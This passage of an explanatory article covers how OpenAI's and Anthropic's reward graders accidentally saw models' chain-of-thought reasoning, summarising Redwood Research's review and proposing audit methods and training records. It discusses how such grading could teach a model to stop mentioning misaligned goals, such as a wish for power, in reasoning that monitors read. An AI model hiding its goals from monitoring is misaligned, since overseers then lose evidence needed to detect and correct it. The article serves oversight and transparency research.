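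One check Redwood proposes is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward process receives. If 8% of them contain reasoning, a reader who knows it shouldn't be there has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%, so this method would probably have missed the smaller error. Redwood therefore also suggests a test that software can run on a large scale. It changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation.

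Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood believes that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think these incidents are the main reason. He suspects that Claude doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its answers and sometimes reasons in the answer. If he is right, training on answers can change the reasoning even if no grader sees it, and fixing the technical errors would leave this larger source of pressure in place.

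### How OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly preventing this kind of training. OpenAI then found that it had made a similar mistake. The language models that grade transcripts during reinforcement learning are not supposed to see the reasoning, but some of them did during the training of several recent models. OpenAI discovered this after building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training runs. Until then, neither OpenAI nor Redwood, a well-informed outside group, knew which evidence was still unaffected by training.

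Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's investigation. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts at a task, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially harmed its ability to monitor the models, for two main reasons:

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores.
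- A measure of how much the models' reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agrees. It estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that news of the grading would otherwise have added. But it objects that neither finding would reveal a small but important effect. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered its score only there, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its reasoning. Neither the average reward nor the general measure would then change noticeably.

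The first finding may not rule out small effects, because the graders themselves are inconsistent. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, using the difference in scores between two wordings of the grader's instructions as a baseline. If changing the wording alone changes the score in, say, 3% of cases, a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go undetected.

Whether such a small effect matters depends on the amount of training. In Redwood's example, the penalty would reach 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, an arithmetic error.) Redwood argues that training at a large company may be so extensive that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the amounts in most published experiments on this question. The corrected figure is ten times smaller, which weakens this argument, but outsiders can't tell whether it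 still holds because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. In all but one of them, this grading affected more samples than it had in any of the released models, and various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, didn't substantially change. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but would like to see the same experiments for rarer ones, such as occasional mentions of a misaligned goal, because training may change some properties faster than others.

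Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the grading taught the models to hide signs of misaligned goals. Even if it did, Redwood expects the reasoning would usually still reveal a harmful action the model was trying to carry out. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals, which they also need to measure a lasting trait.

According to Redwood's review, how convincing the argument is depends on how readers treat information that OpenAI left out. Those who assume the missing details are favorable will find it very reasonable, while those who suspect OpenAI of choosing which details to publish will find it not at all convincing. Redwood takes a position between these two and draws its conclusions only from what OpenAI published. After seeing an early version of the review, OpenAI updated its post to answer Redwood's most important questions.

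### What a record of each score's use would contain

To trust a claim that several methods agree about a trait, an outsider would need a record of which scores affected the reward, the training data, the choice between versions and the decision to release. Here is an invented example for an assistant that did well on every measure of sycophancy:

| Evidence | Use in training | Use in choosing between versions | What a good result adds |
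|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rating | source of the reward | compared 12 versions | little |
| Self-report | no direct reward, but training included texts about the assistant's character | none | little |
| Flip rate | none | compared 12 versions | some, after a retest on new questions |
| Projection | none, but the reward judge's labels defined the direction | none | less than its absence from training suggests |
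| Written reasoning | graders saw it in 2% of episodes by accident | none | some, depending on how much the grading affected it |

If the record showed only which scores were used as rewards, four of the five measures would seem to have had no influence on training. An outsider therefore also needs to know where each measure's labels came from, which models served as judges, and how many versions the developer compared, including those that failed.

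The record also has to cover the model's predecessors. Redwood points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning could pass from one model to the next. A model could therefore have inherited the effects of earlier grading even if no grader ever saw its own reasoning.

Such a record should come from logs of what the graders actually received, not from a statement of policy. Anthropic had a practice of not training on reasoning when two technical errors exposed it, and OpenAI's graders saw reasoning they weren't supposed to see. Developers should back the logs with tests of whether changing the reasoning changes the reward. Redwood also suggests publishing a ratio, the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. A ratio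 of 0.01 would mean that access typically shifted the reward by a hundredth of its standard deviation. There could still be a large effect on a few transcripts, so a reviewer would also want to see the largest differences.

Companies are unlikely to publish everything in such a record, because it would reveal how they train their models. They could let outside reviewers inspect it in confidence and let the reviewers publish their conclusions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, and Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's post. To check a claim of convergence, reviewers would need the training logs as well as the finished report, because both companies' mistakes were in parts of training that nobody had thought to report.
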